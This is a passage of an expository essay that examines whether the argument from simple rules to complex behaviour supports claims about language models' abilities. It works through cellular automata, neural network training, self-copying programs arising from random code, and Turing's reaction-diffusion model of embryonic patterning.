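# Emergence and language models: what the argument from simple rules to complex behaviour shows

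## The argument from simple rules and the systems it compares

The simple-rules argument compares artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, with other systems in which simple rules produce complex behaviour. The standard examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow one short rule, and developing embryos, in which cells responding largely to their surroundings build a whole animal. Neural networks also rest on simple operations and a simple training method, and the argument's conclusion is that they too can, or will, acquire rich abilities.

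People mostly make the argument about large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and often in reply to someone who is unimpressed. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made it informally in a November 2024 interview, which appears at the end of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Olah said some people find neural networks disappointing because they seem to be simple rules plus a lot of engineering to make them bigger. He compared this to calling evolution boring because it is only a few simple rules run for a long time. Those rules produced all of life, and for Olah the beauty is that "the simplicity generates complexity". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Olah co-authored, studies the mechanisms inside one Anthropic model. It also compares training to evolution,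 noting that evolution's straightforward principles produce intricate organisms and that simple training algorithms likewise seem to produce complicated mechanisms.

People who are unimpressed by language models have their own stock phrases, including "glorified autocomplete", "just next-token predictors" and "stochastic parrots", which Lin (2026) collects in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. As Lin points out, the last began as shorthand for a much broader critique of the models' scale, data and harms, and it lost most of that meaning as it spread. In popular use, the phrases imply that language models can do little because something about them is simple. Neither side disputes the simplicity, but they do not always have the same simple thing in mind. Seeing the difference requires knowing roughly how both kinds of system work.

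### A cellular automaton, worked by hand

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps. Each cell is in one of a small number of states, such as on or off, and one fixed rule determines its next state using only the present states of the cells near it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the example of a row of students. A student wears a hat in the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her wears a hat in this one. If only the middle student in a long row starts with a hat, then in the next class the students on either side of her have hats and she has none. In the class after that, the two hats are each one seat further out, and in the following class there are four hats, on alternate seats. Drawing the rows for many classes one under another produces triangles nested inside larger triangles, although each student responds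 only to her two neighbours.

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Its grid is a flat sheet of squares without edges. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The rule is this:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
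- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

All cells change at once. There are no players and no further input, so the starting pattern settles everything that follows.

Take three live cells in a horizontal line, a pattern with the name "blinker". To find the next step, count the live neighbours of every cell nearby:

```
start          live neighbours    after step 1    after step 2

. . . . .      1 2 3 2 1          . . # . .       . . . . .
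. # # # .      1 1 2 1 1          . . # . .       . # # # .
. . . . .      1 2 3 2 1          . . # . .       . . . . .
```

The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. The other dead cells touch at most two and stay dead. The line is now vertical. At the second step, the same process makes it horizontal again, and the cycle repeats forever. The rule contains nothing about lines, turning, or repeating every two steps.

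Other starting patterns behave in far more complex ways than a blinker. One with five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle and produces gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. A suitably built pattern can carry out any computation. In *A New Kind of Science*, a 2002 book built around such systems, Stephen Wolfram concludes that simple rules and simple starting conditions can produce highly complex behaviour. He also makes the much larger claim that this accounts for most of the complexity in nature.

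### A neural network in the same terms

The counterpart of a cell is a unit, or "neuron". A unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In symbols,

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is one more adjustable number. A common choice of $f$ keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and 1, and $b = 0$, the unit's output is 2.5. Change the second weight to −1 and the total is −1.5, so the output is 0.

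Networks stack such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which has two main kinds of layer. According to Lindsey and colleagues, one kind uses collections of neurons to process information at each position in the text, and the other, called attention, moves information between positions. Attention needs a few other operations, but those are short formulas too. Unlike the cells in the Game of Life, which all follow exactly the same rule, the units of a network share a formula but each has its own weights. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion of these adjustable numbers, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a philosophical paper on how language models work.

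A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as a single token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, of which there may be about 100,000. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", for which a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". To write a longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again.

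No one sets the weights by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses this in an explainer on emergence: the weights begin as random numbers, and the programmers specify how the network is to learn from data but not how it is to produce its results. In the first and largest stage of training, pre-training, the data are an enormous body of text and the task is next-token prediction. The text itself supplies the right answers. For each position the training program calculates a loss,

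$$L = -\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If "Berlin" got a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Perfect confidence in the right token would bring it to zero.

The program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

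$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Here $\partial L/\partial w$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. This is gradient descent, usually called *stochastic* gradient descent because in practice each step uses a small random batch of the text. The program repeats the step an enormous number of times.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is not yet a chatbot. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, ran a small one on a laptop and asked it who was president in 1880. In ordinary text, a fragment like that is probably followed by more about the president rather than a name, and the model invented material in the style of a political history book. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and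 then with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main forms of reinforcement learning. In one, the reward reflects human preferences between outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). In the other, the model is rewarded for correct answers on tasks where they can be verified, such as mathematics and programming.

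As Lin emphasises, these later stages change the same weights that pre-training set, so they are not a filter on top of an unaltered predictor. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but this describes the form of its output and no longer fully describes what its training rewarded.

### Three things "the simple rule" can mean

When someone says a neural network follows a simple rule, they may mean the operation of one unit, the training procedure or the training objective.

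The *unit operation* is the multiplying, adding and thresholding described above, which the network performs whenever it runs, in training and in use. Of the three, it most closely matches the rule of the Game of Life, because a great many small parts apply it and together produce the behaviour of the whole. A critic who calls a language model "just linear algebra" is referring to this operation.

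The *training procedure* is gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights and is not used when the trained model answers a question. Lindsey and colleagues are referring to this procedure when they call training algorithms simple, and it is usually compared to evolution. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky held that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and Naomi Saphra, who studies the insides of language models, says the same of AI and stochastic gradient descent in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025).

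The *training objective* is the score that training is meant to improve, which in pre-training is accuracy at predicting the next token. *Words as Difference Makers* refers to this objective when it calls the core idea of these models "astonishingly simple". The blog post *in context paradox* also refers to it, likening next-word prediction to an evolutionary pressure under which a model has to develop internal mechanisms. The biological counterpart is reproductive success, which determines which variants selection keeps. The Game of Life has no counterpart, because nothing in it scores a grid as better or worse.

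A language model's unit operations, training procedure and training objective are easy to confuse. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, mentions the procedure and the objective together in the opening sentence, which is correct, since a language model has both. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports critics who dismiss the models as mere statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction, as if these were versions of one complaint. But the operations, the procedure and the objective can each change while the others stay the same. RLHF introduces a new objective, but the units still multiply and add. One could also keep the units and the objective but search for good weights by random mutation and selection instead of gradient descent, though this would be very slow. The update rule of Life and next-token prediction are therefore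 different kinds of rule, and a writer who argues from the first to the second needs to explain why what holds for the first should hold for the second.

### The argument in two forms

The simple-rules argument has a modest form and an ambitious one. The modest form, the *defensive use*, only answers an objection, namely that a network cannot have rich abilities because its rule is too simple. Scott Alexander's essay in February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, is a clear example. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, Alexander writes, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, and is really doing the sum. In the same way, the fact that next-token prediction shaped a model does not settle what goes on inside it. (Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off. The closer human match for next-token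 prediction is the brain's own learning, which on one influential theory works by predicting what the senses will report next.) Set out in steps, the defensive use is:

1. In some systems, simple rules produce complex behaviour.
2. Rich abilities, such as reasoning and planning, are forms of complex behaviour, and nothing marks them off as forms that simple rules cannot produce.
3. So the simplicity of a system's rules does not, by itself, show that the system lacks rich abilities.
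4. The objector's only reason for denying that a neural network has rich abilities is that its rules are simple.
5. So the objection fails, and other evidence has to decide whether the network has them.

People seldom say premise 2 aloud.

The *predictive use* goes on to a conclusion about a particular network:

1. In cellular automata, embryos and evolution, simple rules produce complex behaviour that nobody wrote into the rules.
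2. This neural network also rests on simple rules, applied a very large number of times.
3. A system that resembles those others in this respect will produce complex behaviour too.
4. The complex behaviour of this network includes, or will include, a certain ability.
5. So this network has that ability, or will gain it.

The blog post *emergent phenomena a universal feature* comes close to this. It argues that because language models are extremely complex, we can be certain that things nobody planned will emerge, and it lists code, mathematics and logic as examples. Since the post starts from the complexity of the finished model, it in effect assumes the first three steps and argues for the fourth. CSET's explainer is more cautious. It describes every ability of a neural network as emergent, in the sense that people design only the simple structure and the training algorithm, and warns that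 dangerous abilities *could* arise unpredictably in future models. The claim that a given model *will* have a given ability would also require premises 3 and 4.

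## What cellular automata show about simple rules

Both forms of the simple-rules argument start from the premise that simple rules produce complex behaviour in some systems. Cellular automata establish this most clearly, because anyone can write down the whole rule, run it and check the result by hand. But even the smallest automata show that we can infer little from this premise about any one system.

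### The 256 elementary rules

The elementary automata are a single row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule must give an outcome for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Wolfram numbered them by listing the eight outcomes in a fixed order, from 111 down to 000, and reading the list as a binary number. In binary, 110 is 01101110, so Rule 110 is this table:

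```
cell with its neighbours   111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
next colour of the cell     0    1    1    0    1    1    1    0
```

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the same rule in words. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Nothing else changes. From one black cell, the first rows are:

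```
step 0                 1
step 1               1 1
step 2             1 1 1
step 3           1 1 0 1
step 4         1 1 1 1 1
step 5       1 1 0 0 0 1
step 6     1 1 1 0 0 1 1
step 7   1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1
```

The 0 at step 3, for instance, is there because that cell and both its neighbours were black at step 2.

The row of students with hats follows Rule 90, in which a cell is black at the next step exactly when its two neighbours differ. Starting from one black cell, the pattern is back to two black cells at step 4, each four places from the start. Each of these repeats the growth of the original cell until the two patterns meet, and at step 8 only two black cells remain, each eight places from the start. This repetition at doubling sizes produces the nested triangles. It also makes the pattern easy to predict, since one can work out a distant row without drawing the rows before it.

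Rule 30 differs from Rule 90 in only two of the eight table entries, but its pattern from one black cell is largely irregular, apart from diagonal stripes on the left. Wolfram examined the column directly below the starting cell for a million steps and found no repetition and no statistical test that could distinguish it from a random sequence. He later offered prizes for answering questions about this column, the first being whether it ever becomes periodic (Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*). In October 2026, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a project site on the problem, still reported no proof.

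Rule 110 produces a regular background with small localized structures that move across it, collide and change one another. When Wolfram started the rule from one black cell, he had to run it for about 2,780 steps before the outcome was clear. A single structure survives, and the behaviour then repeats every 240 steps.

Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by what they do from random starting rows. Eppstein (2009), in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, summarises them roughly as follows:

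- Class 1: all cells end up the same.
- Class 2: the row settles into scattered patterns that stay still or repeat.
- Class 3: the disorder of the start persists indefinitely.
- Class 4: everything else, including rules with complex interacting structures.

If mirror images and black-white reversals count as the same rule, there are 88 different elementary rules. *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality* (2015) puts 8 of them in class 1, 65 in class 2, 11 in class 3 and 4 in class 4. Rule 110 is in class 4. Rules 30 and 90 are both in class 3, since Rule 90 produces a neatly nested pattern only from special starting states, such as a single black cell. All 88 rules are equally short, but the 73 in classes 1 and 2 behave dully. The classes also don't help anyone predict which rules will be interesting. Eppstein points out that people have to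 watch a rule run before they can classify it, and that they put the Game of Life in class 4 largely because that class was meant to describe rules like it.

### Gliders as signals

In the Game of Life, the best-known moving structure is the glider. Its five live cells return to their original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

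. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

Early players of the Game of Life found the glider while following the five-cell pattern that takes 1,103 steps to settle. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* describes how the same run led to a second discovery. At step 785, a shape appears that players named the queen bee, which behaves in an orderly way for a while and then breaks up. Players found that two small square blocks stabilise it, so that it shuttles back and forth forever, and that two queen bees produce a glider whenever they collide. In November 1970, this led to the glider gun, which emits a glider every 30 steps without end.

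A glider gun can send signals. *The X-rule* (2015) adopts Life's convention that a glider in the stream stands for 1 and a gap stands for 0. The logic gates depend on two gliders destroying each other completely when they meet at right angles with the right timing.

A NOT gate sends a gun's steady stream of gliders across an input stream. Each glider in the input collides with one from the gun and both vanish, so the gun's gliders get through only where the input has a gap. The gun's stream is then the input with its 1s and 0s exchanged.

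An AND gate for inputs A and B sends a reversed copy of A, made in this way, across B. A glider in B survives only where the reversed copy has a gap, which is where A had a glider, so B's stream keeps gliders only where both inputs had them. A pattern called an "eater" absorbs any leftover gliders and repairs itself.

NOT and AND are enough to build any logic circuit. Conway and two co-authors wrote in their book *Winning Ways* that from this point a computer is "just an engineering problem" (quoted in *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability*, 2022). Enthusiasts have since built, for example, a pattern that emits a spaceship (a moving pattern) at times corresponding to the prime numbers, and another that runs the Game of Life inside the Game of Life.

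### How Cook proved Rule 110 universal

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal too. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. He writes in the abstract that he developed it while working as Wolfram's assistant on *A New Kind of Science*.

The proof is a chain of translations that starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation. If every Turing machine can be translated into a starting row for Rule 110, then Rule 110 is universal.

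Cook first translates the machine into a *tag system*, which repeatedly deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds new ones at the end. The first deleted symbol alone determines what is added. He then translates the tag system into a *cyclic tag system*, which has only two symbols, Y and N, and a fixed list of strings that it cycles through, one per step. At each step it deletes the first symbol and adds the current string from the list to the end only if the deleted symbol was Y. For example, if the list is NY, Y and the starting string is YN, the first step deletes Y and adds NY, giving NNY. The second step deletes N and adds nothing, giving NY. With a suitable list and enough steps, a cyclic tag system can imitate any computer.

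The last translation turns the cyclic tag system into a row of black and white cells. The middle of the row encodes the string of Ys and Ns. To the right, a pattern that repeats forever encodes the list. To the left, another endless pattern supplies the structures that stop newly added symbols from moving. Collisions between the structures delete and add symbols. Wolfram Science's *the rule 110 cellular automaton* shows two objects made of the same four localized structures, which differ only in the spaces between them. Martínez, Adamatzky and Morita (2018), in *Logical Gates via Gliders Collisions*, count 11 gliders and a glider gun in the whole construction.

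Cook's 2009 paper turns all this into a procedure that a program could follow. Given a Turing machine, the procedure produces a starting row from which the sequence 01101001101000 will eventually appear if and only if the machine halts. The simulation at first seemed to need exponentially more time than the original machine, but Neary and Woods showed in 2006 that it needs only polynomially more.

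This result strongly supports the defensive use of the argument. The rule is a table with eight entries, about as simple as a rule can be, yet it can carry out any computation.

### The program is in the starting state

Rule 110 is universal, which means that for every computation there is a starting row that carries it out. The proof does not show that Rule 110 will compute anything in particular without such a row. The eight-entry table contains no program for adding or sorting, so anyone who wants Rule 110 to add must write the program into the starting row, along with the numbers.

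Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, require the encoding of the input and the decoding of the result to be simpler than the computation itself, so that the automaton isn't credited with computation done elsewhere, such as by the people who prepare the starting row. Rule 110 meets this requirement, since they show that its encoding and decoding take only polynomial time. The rule therefore does compute, but the starting row determines what it computes. That row also has to be infinitely long, with a repeating pattern on each side, and according to Esolang's *Rule 110* nobody knows whether the rule is still universal from a finite pattern.

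Typical runs look nothing like the constructions. Eppstein reports that the great majority of what remains from random starts in Life is small patterns that either stay still or repeat every two steps. In one large experiment, a well-known oscillator of period 15 turned up once in about 1.6 million patterns. The glider gun is a complex structure with a negligible chance of arising from a random pattern, according to *X-Rule's Precursor is also Logically Universal* (2016). By comparison, the pattern that Brice Due built to imitate a single cell of another automaton covers about 4 million cells and takes 35,328 steps of Life for each step of the automaton it imitates. Eppstein notes that nobody has proved what a random Life grid does in the very long run, and that something like an ecology might develop on a large enough grid over a long enough time, but it would be odd to base a prediction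 on that possibility.

Universality guarantees that a system can carry out any computation, but not that it has a starting state for every interesting behaviour. Cotler and colleagues built a universal automaton that cannot support patterns that copy themselves. People had long assumed that all universal automata could support such patterns, as Life does. The automaton contains moving heads, each able to compute as a Turing machine does. A head marks the cells it visits and stops if it meets another head or another head's marks. Each head can carry out any computation alone, but heads cannot pass information to each other, and the researchers prove that no changing pattern can multiply.

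### Conway's search, and how common rich rules are

Conway experimented for a long time to find a rule that met three conditions, according to Martin Gardner, who introduced the game to the public in *Scientific American* in October 1970. There should be no starting pattern that one can easily prove will grow without limit. Some patterns should nevertheless seem to grow without limit. And some simple patterns should change for a long time before they die out, settle or start to repeat. Conway was therefore looking for a rule whose behaviour was hard to foresee, and the Game of Life is famous because its rule has this property.

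It matters, then, how many rules he could have landed on. Life belongs to a family in which a rule consists of two lists: the numbers of live neighbours at which a dead cell becomes live, and those at which a live cell survives. Life's lists are 3 and 2, 3. Each number from 0 to 8 may be on or off either list, so the family has $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ members. Cohen (2026), in *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata*, checked every one of them for small patterns, nearly all by running every possible 3 × 3 starting block for up to 16 steps:

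| What the rule supports | Rules | Share of the family |
|---|---|---|
| A small pattern that stays still | 62,548 | 24% |
| A small pattern that repeats in place | 57,270 | 22% |
| A glider from a 4 × 4 block | 8,206 | 3.1% |
| A glider from a 3 × 3 block | 424 | 0.16% |

The last two rows show how much the answer depends on the size of the patterns considered. Eppstein used directed searches that could find larger spaceships, and found spaceships in 10,736 of the 16,384 rules in which, as in Life, birth happens at three live neighbours and never at fewer. Cohen also notes that 11 of 20 rules listed in standard references as complex or universal have no 3 × 3 glider at all. *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games* (2020) guesses that many more than thirty rules in the family are universal, and expects that classifying them all will take a long time. There is no single figure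 for how many rules are "rich", because the low figures are for compact gliders of the kind that make Life so active, and the high ones are for patterns that took a deliberate search to find.

Having a glider is also different from showing one. For 33 of the 424 rules, Cohen ran 325 random starts each and saw no coherent movement, although a glider placed by hand on an empty grid travels perfectly well. In 22 of these rules the grid nearly empties, and in the other 11 it fills up, so gliders never get going. Cohen then searched the uncatalogued glider rules for any that fill a random grid with the same small objects as Life. Twenty-four did, and all of them turned out to be Life or its close relative HighLife in disguise, with tables that differ only at neighbour counts that never came up in the runs. (A rule with a rich set of quite different objects would have failed this test.)

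In Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell becomes live if it has three live neighbours, and a live cell survives if it has two or three. Swapping these numbers, so that birth requires two or three live neighbours and survival requires three, gives a rule that is just as simple. But the new rule has no compact glider, and its patterns grow instead of moving.

This counts heavily against premise 3 of the predictive use, that a system resembling the famous examples in the simplicity of its rules will also produce complex behaviour. All 262,144 rules resemble Life in their simplicity. Life differs from its mirror image in a detail of the rule, and in most cases the only known way to find out whether a detail matters is to run the system or search it.

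Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, assigns three trivial, symmetric rules to cells in a repeating order and shows that the row as a whole can behave like Rule 110. More than 90% of random starts settle into this behaviour. Universality may therefore be easier to achieve than a count of single rules suggests, and the parts need not be remarkable. However, the random starts settle only into following Rule 110, and getting a particular computation from it still requires supplying the right row of cells.

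### Irregular output and useful output

Rule 30 often provides the most striking picture in a discussion of simple rules, but it is the least useful example for the simple-rules argument. Its output is complex in the sense that it looks disordered, which is different from showing an ability. Its centre column doesn't answer any question, so it can't be right or wrong. A system that can add, by contrast, gives the right sum for a great many pairs of numbers, and a wrong sum is evidence against that ability.

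Wolfram remarks that there is "a certain simplicity" to perfect randomness. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Computational Life*, two Google researchers, Ettore Randazzo and Luca Versari, discuss an example that shows how randomness differs from structure. A building and the heap of rubble left after its demolition contain the same material. The building follows from a blueprint, but reproducing the heap would require a record of where every fragment lies. A measure based only on unpredictability would therefore rate the rubble above the building.

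For many years the software Mathematica generated random integers with Rule 30, which shows that disordered output can be useful. It gives no reason to expect that a system with such output can also reason or plan. The defensive use of the argument needs examples in which simple rules support organised, task-like behaviour, such as Rule 110 and the Game of Life. Even then, proofs about what these systems can compute answer only an objector who accepts that reasoning and planning are kinds of computation.

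### Self-copying programs from random code

So far the impressive behaviour has come from careful construction rather than random starts, which have produced modest results. The best evidence against this pattern comes from *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024). In its experiments, programs that copy themselves arose from random code, though no goal had been set.

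Their system's rules are nearly as simple as those of a cellular automaton, though it is not one in the usual sense. It holds a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte string, runs the string as a program for a limited time, then cuts it in half and returns the halves to the soup. Programs and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. No fitness function scores the programs or rewards them for copying. In the default version, a few bytes also mutate at random.

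In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The takeover is abrupt, and the researchers detect it by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses far better than a random one. One such program is a loop that copies itself to its partner one byte at a time. It writes the copy backwards, but the copy is identical to the original because the program reads the same in both directions.

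Several controls tested whether the takeover depended on lucky random strings at the start or on mutation. In 1,000 runs of 128 epochs, a takeover happened only 3 times. When the researchers planted one working copier in the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs, so a copier present from the start would often have taken over that early. With no mutation and a fixed order of pairings, about half the runs still produced a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

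This case partly avoids all the earlier objections. Nobody prepared the starting state, copying is organised behaviour and not noise, and the researchers did not select programs for doing it. But they did choose the language, which has ten instructions, including two that copy a byte and two that make loops. Because programs are joined into one string, a program can also overwrite its partner. A self-copier needs all of these things, and only a short arrangement of them has to arise in the soup.

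The other languages they tried suggest how much this matters. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte is enough to copy itself onto the partner, and nearly every run produced a takeover within 1,000 epochs. Randazzo and Versari concede in the interview that if a system had a ready-made copy operation, everything in it might count as a self-replicator and the result would be uninteresting. At the other extreme, SUBLEQ has only one instruction but is still universal. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in it takes 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant they designed to make copying easier. When they planted one, it usually took over. But SUBLEQ, which has the simplest rules of all the languages in the study, was the only one in which no self-copier arose from random code, even after billions of executions.

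In *BFF*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a single self-copier before it has spread. The original system tested about 5 million programs, on average, to produce its first self-copier, while drawing random strings took about 29 million. When the team drew strings in which half the bytes were instructions, the figure fell to 450,000. It fell to 94,000 when they also favoured one byte value that helps a program to find its partner's half of the string. In a suitable language, then, self-copiers are common enough to find by luck. Interaction between programs allows them to spread but is not a special means of discovering them, contrary to what the 2024 paper had suggested.

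It is still remarkable that organised behaviour can arise from random code and take over without anyone asking for it. It is less clear how far this extends beyond copying, which is unusual because a program that can copy itself becomes more common as a result. A program that can do arithmetic has no such advantage unless its environment favours arithmetic. In Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, self-copying and mathematical problem-solving evolved together from random programs, in an environment that set the programs mathematical tasks.

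## What biological development shows about simple rules

If the rules behind biological development are simple, it is a much better example for the simple-rules argument than any cellular automaton. Rule 110 and the Game of Life do nothing useful until someone prepares the right starting state. A fertilised egg in suitable surroundings becomes an animal that can walk, see and learn, even though nobody puts its cells in place and each cell responds mostly to nearby chemicals and contacts.

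### Turing's mechanism

The best-known simple rule in development comes from Alan Turing's *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), which proposes how a nearly spherical embryo could develop into an animal such as a horse. Chemical reactions and diffusion act the same way in every direction, so a perfectly symmetrical embryo would stay symmetrical. But real embryos always contain tiny random differences in concentration, and in some chemical mixtures these differences grow.

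This is surprising, because diffusion normally evens differences out. Turing showed how it can do the opposite, using an example of two neighbouring cells that each contain two chemicals, X and Y. Inside each cell, reactions produce X at the rate $5X - 6Y + 1$ and Y at the rate $6X - 7Y + 1$. More X therefore speeds up the production of both, and more Y slows both down, so X is now called an activator and Y an inhibitor. When both concentrations are 1, both rates are zero and nothing changes. Y diffuses between the cells nine times as easily as X.

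Now suppose the first cell has slightly too much of both chemicals and the second has too little by the same amounts (0.94 of X and 0.98 of Y). In the first cell:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Rate of production by reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Rate of leakage to the second cell | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Net rate of change | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The excesses of X and Y in the first cell grow, and the shortages in the second cell grow equally fast. In an isolated cell, the extra Y would build up and bring both chemicals back to 1. Here most of the extra Y leaks into the second cell, where it suppresses X even further.

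The same process in a sheet of tissue produces spots or stripes. A place with slightly more activator makes more of both activator and inhibitor. The inhibitor spreads away quickly, so too little remains to stop growth there, but enough reaches the surrounding tissue to prevent a second spot from forming close by. Farther out, the inhibitor is weaker and another spot can form. Random differences determine where the spots are, while the rates of reaction and diffusion largely determine their spacing. Unlike Rule 110, this system doesn't need a carefully designed starting state.

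### When an even mixture becomes unstable

The mechanism works only for some reaction and diffusion rates. Let $u$ and $v$ be small departures of the activator and the inhibitor from their even concentrations. As long as they stay small, they follow

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D_u\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + au + bv, \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = D_v\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2} + cu + dv,$$

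where $D_u$ and $D_v$ are the speeds of diffusion and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ describe how each chemical affects the production of both. Tyson (2026), in *Revisiting Turing's Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, goes through the analysis. Without diffusion, the mixture must be stable, so that a disturbance which is the same everywhere dies out. This requires

$$a + d < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad ad - bc > 0.$$

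Next, take a disturbance in the form of a ripple with wavelength $2\pi/q$. Diffusion flattens short ripples faster than long ones, and its effect is to replace $a$ with $a - D_uq^2$ and $d$ with $d - D_vq^2$. The ripple then grows if

$$(ad - bc) - (aD_v + dD_u)\,q^2 + D_uD_v\,q^4 < 0.$$

Plotted against $q^2$, the left side is a U-shaped curve. It dips below zero for some wavelengths exactly when

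$$aD_v + dD_u > 2\sqrt{D_uD_v(ad - bc)}.$$

Suppose the four coefficients are $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 2$ and $d = -1.5$. Then $a + d = -0.5$ and $ad - bc = 0.5$, so the mixture is stable without diffusion. Choose units in which the activator diffuses at speed 1, and let the inhibitor diffuse at speed $D$. The last condition becomes

$$D - 1.5 > 2\sqrt{0.5D}.$$

Squaring both sides gives $D^2 - 5D + 2.25 > 0$, which holds when $D$ is below 0.5 or above 4.5. The lower range is ruled out because $D - 1.5$ must be positive. Patterns therefore form from small disturbances once the inhibitor diffuses more than 4.5 times as fast as the activator. At $D = 4$, every small ripple fades. At $D = 10$, ripples with wavelengths between about 7 and 25 units grow and all others fade, which is why the pattern has a characteristic spacing.

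The analysis covers only small disturbances. Turing also calculated a pattern of three stripes on a ring of 20 cells. Tyson found that the values Turing used lie right at the edge of instability, where small ripples do not grow. Large ripples still produce the stripes.

The equations are equally simple at $D = 4$ and $D = 10$, but only one of the two systems turns a nearly even mixture into a pattern. As with the rules close to the Game of Life, we cannot tell from a rule's simplicity whether anything interesting will happen.

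### Evidence from skin and fingers

Biologists largely ignored Turing's idea for years. According to *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development*, many preferred Lewis Wolpert's theory of positional information, in which a cell detects its position from the concentration of a chemical and develops accordingly. There is now good evidence that some tissues use a mechanism like Turing's. In *Fundamental limits on symmetry breaking by Turing-like activator-inhibitor mechanisms*, Muzatko, Daga and Hiscock (2026) consider the clearest examples to be hair follicles, fingerprints and the joints within fingers. In these tissues a pattern of molecules appears before the cells crowd together or the tissue changes shape, which suggests that chemistry starts the process.

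Experiments on growing digits also support the idea. Inserting a piece of foil into a developing digit disturbs the proportions of its bones. *Self-organized BMP signaling dynamics underlie the development and evolution of digit segmentation* takes this as a sign that something has to diffuse along the digit.

Raspopovic and colleagues proposed that digits form through a Turing system involving two signalling molecules, BMP and WNT, and the gene *Sox9*. *LimbNET*, a platform for simulating limb development, reproduced their model, which forms five stripes in a limb bud. The researchers also simulated placing beads soaked in each signalling molecule among cultured limb cells. A BMP bead raised *Sox9* activity nearby, while a WNT bead lowered it nearby and raised it farther away, as in the real experiments. However, the model also includes a gradient of another signal, FGF, running from the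 tip of the limb bud towards the body, so the stripes organise themselves within a limb that already has a direction.

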